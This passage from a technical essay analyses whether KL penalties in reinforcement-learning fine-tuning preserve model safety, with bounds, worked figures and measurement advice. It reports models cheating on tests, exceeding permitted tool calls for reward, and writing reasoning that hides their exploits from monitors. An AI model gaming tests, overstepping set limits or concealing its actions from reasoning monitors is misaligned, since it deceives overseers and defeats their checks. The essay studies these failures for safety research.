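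With a pass-or-fail reward and a very small $\beta$, the optimal policy produces only successful responses, in the same proportions as the reference, so its safety rate equals the reference's safety rate among successful responses. Suppose the reference solves a programming problem honestly 2% of the time and cheats on the tests 0.5% of the time. Cheating makes up a fifth of the successes, so ideal training raises it from 0.5% to 20%. On a harder problem with the same cheating rate but an honest success rate of 0.1%, cheating would reach 83%. Difficult problems are therefore riskier even if the reference cheats on them no more often than on easy ones.

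The shift is larger when breaking a rule earns more reward than following it. At $\beta=0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds of breaking the rule relative to following it by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks of this kind for Qwen3.5-4B. In one, the model completes jobs by calling an outside service. The instructions limit the number of calls, and the model can finish the basic job within that limit, but extra calls let it do more work and earn more reward.

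Training on the task reward raised the share of profitable violations, those that earned more than any permitted strategy could, from 12.5% to 70.8%. The share of attempts that finished the job without any violation fell from 72.9% to 25.0%. When the instructions allowed the extra calls, the same training raised the work score from 0.834 to 0.999, so an ordinary capability test would have shown only the improvement.

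Even when only a quarter of the training tasks conflicted with the rules, profitable violations rose from 18.8% early in training to 97.9% after 128 updates. Shen also subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the record of the model's actions contained a violation. Training with this penalty from the start eliminated profitable violations on the paired tests and raised safe completion to 91.7%, while the work score with full permission was 0.965. Changing the reward removes the covariance directly, but only for violations that the developer can detect.

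### Bounds that allow almost any change

For prompts where safety and success are not independent, Cho and colleagues prove a worst-case limit:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]\big|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Consider again a model whose compliance with a dangerous request rises from one in a million to 99%. The chi-squared divergence is at least

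$$\frac{(0.99-10^{-6})^2}{10^{-6}\,(1-10^{-6})}\approx 980{,}000$$

Its square root is 990. A safety rate cannot change by more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing. For this model, the bound is below 1 only while compliance is under about 0.1%, and a rise to 0.1% is already a thousandfold increase.

The bound is loose because one step in its proof replaces the variation of safety under the reference with its largest possible value. The variance bound from the previous section uses the actual standard deviation, 0.001 here, and gives the true change of 0.99. To use it, a developer would have to know both the rate of a very rare failure and the chi-squared divergence on that prompt.

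Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any event to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. This bound reaches 1 at 2 nats, so it rules out no change from there on, and it is loose for rare events at smaller divergences. At 0.01 nats, it allows a rise of 7 percentage points, while the exact two-outcome formula lets the one-in-a-million event reach only 0.16%. At 1 nat, the figures are 71 points and 9.5%. The bound is loose for rare events because it has to hold for every event, including one that starts near 50%, where a small divergence can move the probability that far.

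Weak penalties do not force the divergence anywhere near the range where this bound is informative. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can gain at most 1 unit over the reference, so its penalty cannot exceed 1 and its average divergence cannot exceed $1/\beta$ nats. For the coefficients Cho and colleagues used, that limit is 1,000 or 10,000 nats. Guaranteeing less than 2 nats would require a coefficient above 0.5, and the guarantee would hold only on average over the training prompts. These bounds therefore do not explain why the trained models stayed safe, if they did.

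### Experiments that vary the penalty

Few experiments vary the KL coefficient and measure safety. None repeats the most relevant comparison, training on ordinary mathematics at several coefficients and then counting refusals. The closest work examines cheating on programming tests.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They trained the models on very hard programming problems, but the tests had three weaknesses. For example, a program could exit with a success code before the tests ran. The instructions described the weaknesses and told the model not to exploit them. They used KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and added 0.1 in a further set of runs with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model.

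All four models learned to cheat at most of the penalty coefficients. They cheated sooner and more consistently at lower coefficients, so the penalty did restrain cheating somewhat. The size of the reward may explain why the penalty did not do more. Passing the tests earned 4 units of reward, so under the ideal formula, before any normalization, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ would multiply the odds of passing by $e^{40}$.

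The researchers also tested whether cheating led to wider misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or framing a colleague. The 7-billion-parameter model's combined misalignment score was 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% with a penalty of 0.02. For the larger Olmo model with one style of instructions, the score was 8.6% with no penalty and 4.4% with a penalty of 0.1. These last two scores were among the three highest in a large set of runs, so the difference is only weak evidence that the penalty helps.

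A follow-up by UK AISI repeated the Olmo experiment with three random seeds and added one Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The models cheated with or without a KL penalty, but with a penalty coefficient of 0.02, their written reasoning much more often described an honest attempt at the problem and left out the exploit. For Qwen, this mismatch appeared in about 70% of cases without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

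The researchers argue that a model can use these exploits without working them out in writing, so mentioning them earns no extra reward. The penalty then pulls the model's reasoning toward the reference model's, which normally describes a real attempt. Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the mismatch between reasoning and code. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the two didn't match made nearly all of the reasoning consistent with the code, though a model might learn just to satisfy the judge that checks for this.

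Models that wrote openly about cheating scored about three times higher on the misalignment tests. The KL penalty was therefore associated with lower measured misalignment, but it hid the cheating from anyone monitoring the reasoning. Golechha and colleagues had noted that unfaithful reasoning may also make misalignment harder to detect with such tests, so the lower score may overstate the benefit.

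Results with learned rewards are similar. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a weak judge with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the policies exploited the weak one to a similar extent at every setting. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that larger coefficients kept a small summarization model closer to its reference, but a method that suppressed updates where the reward model was unreliable scored higher with a separate evaluator, at a moderate divergence. The paper argues that a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction.

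The best evidence for the penalty comes from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. This can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that Soligo and colleagues suppressed this effect with a KL penalty. The protection was fragile, because a little further training without the penalty brought out the wider misbehaviour.

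A stronger KL penalty can also hold back training that is meant to improve safety, so a tight limit is useful only once the reference model has the behaviour worth keeping. *Safety Instincts* (2025) rewarded a model for confident responses, which strengthened its refusals. With a coefficient of 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7% of attacks, but its scores on a reasoning test and a coding test fell by 5.6 and 3.7 points. With 0.005 it resisted 98.3% and had the best general ability, and with 0.01 it resisted only 93.6%. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety training with a smaller coefficient produced models that stayed safer after later fine-tuning, within a range of divergences that preserved helpfulness.

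### What to measure

A developer can learn more from the divergence on safety-relevant prompts than from the divergence that training code reports on mathematics. A suitable set of prompts would include harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and tasks with a known way to cheat. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds this separate divergence to the training loss. It puts the reference first in the KL divergence, which penalizes a drop in refusals on those prompts even when none appear in the task data. With the reference first, a rise in compliance from one in a million to 99% counts as 4.6 nats instead of 13.6.

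Sampling error is easier to avoid in a test than in training. Both models give probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, so the code can compute the exact divergence there instead of estimating it from the sampled token. If the first token decides whether the model complies, a rise in compliance from one in a million to 1% shows up even when every sampled response is a refusal. The divergence is still small, but the density ratio for the complying token is 10,000, a much clearer warning. A record of the largest ratios should skip tokens that remain extremely unlikely under the trained model, because their ratios can be large for trivial reasons.

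Alongside the mean KL divergence over prompts, a report needs to include the total for each response, the largest divergence at any single position and the largest total on any prompt, because averaging can hide a single lost refusal. It should also record which tokens diverge, since a hand-written list of complying words would miss formatting tokens. On harmful prompts, Fu and colleagues found large divergences at formatting such as "Title" and the asterisks that start bold text, as well as at words like "Sure". One method of supervised safety training corrected several of the words but left the formatting tokens largely uncorrected.

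Models that reason before they answer need separate KL divergence figures for the reasoning and the answer. In the UK AISI experiments, divergence on the reasoning was lower when the model concealed its cheating, so a low value there is not reassuring. The test should also include responses that begin with a fixed piece of harmful text, to detect shallow safety training.

A KL divergence figure cannot replace a count of what the model does. To show with 95% confidence that a model complies with fewer than one in 10,000 harmful requests, a developer needs about 30,000 responses with no failures. I-Controversial has 40 prompts, so it can detect only large changes. Developers should also report results separately for each model and test set. In the results from Cho and colleagues, harmful answers rose for the 32-billion-parameter model, but the pooled average hides the rise. For agents, the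 count should come from a record of their actions, as in Shen, because the finished work can look perfect even after a violation.

Before training, the developer can sample responses from the reference model on the training tasks, keep those that earn full reward, and measure the share that are unsafe. With a weak KL penalty, this share estimates what ideal training would produce, although shared parameters can make the actual share higher or lower, and a modest sample can miss rare behaviour. To test whether the KL penalty itself protects safety, the developer needs a second run with the same data and a KL coefficient of zero, and should compare the two runs when they have made equal gains on the task.
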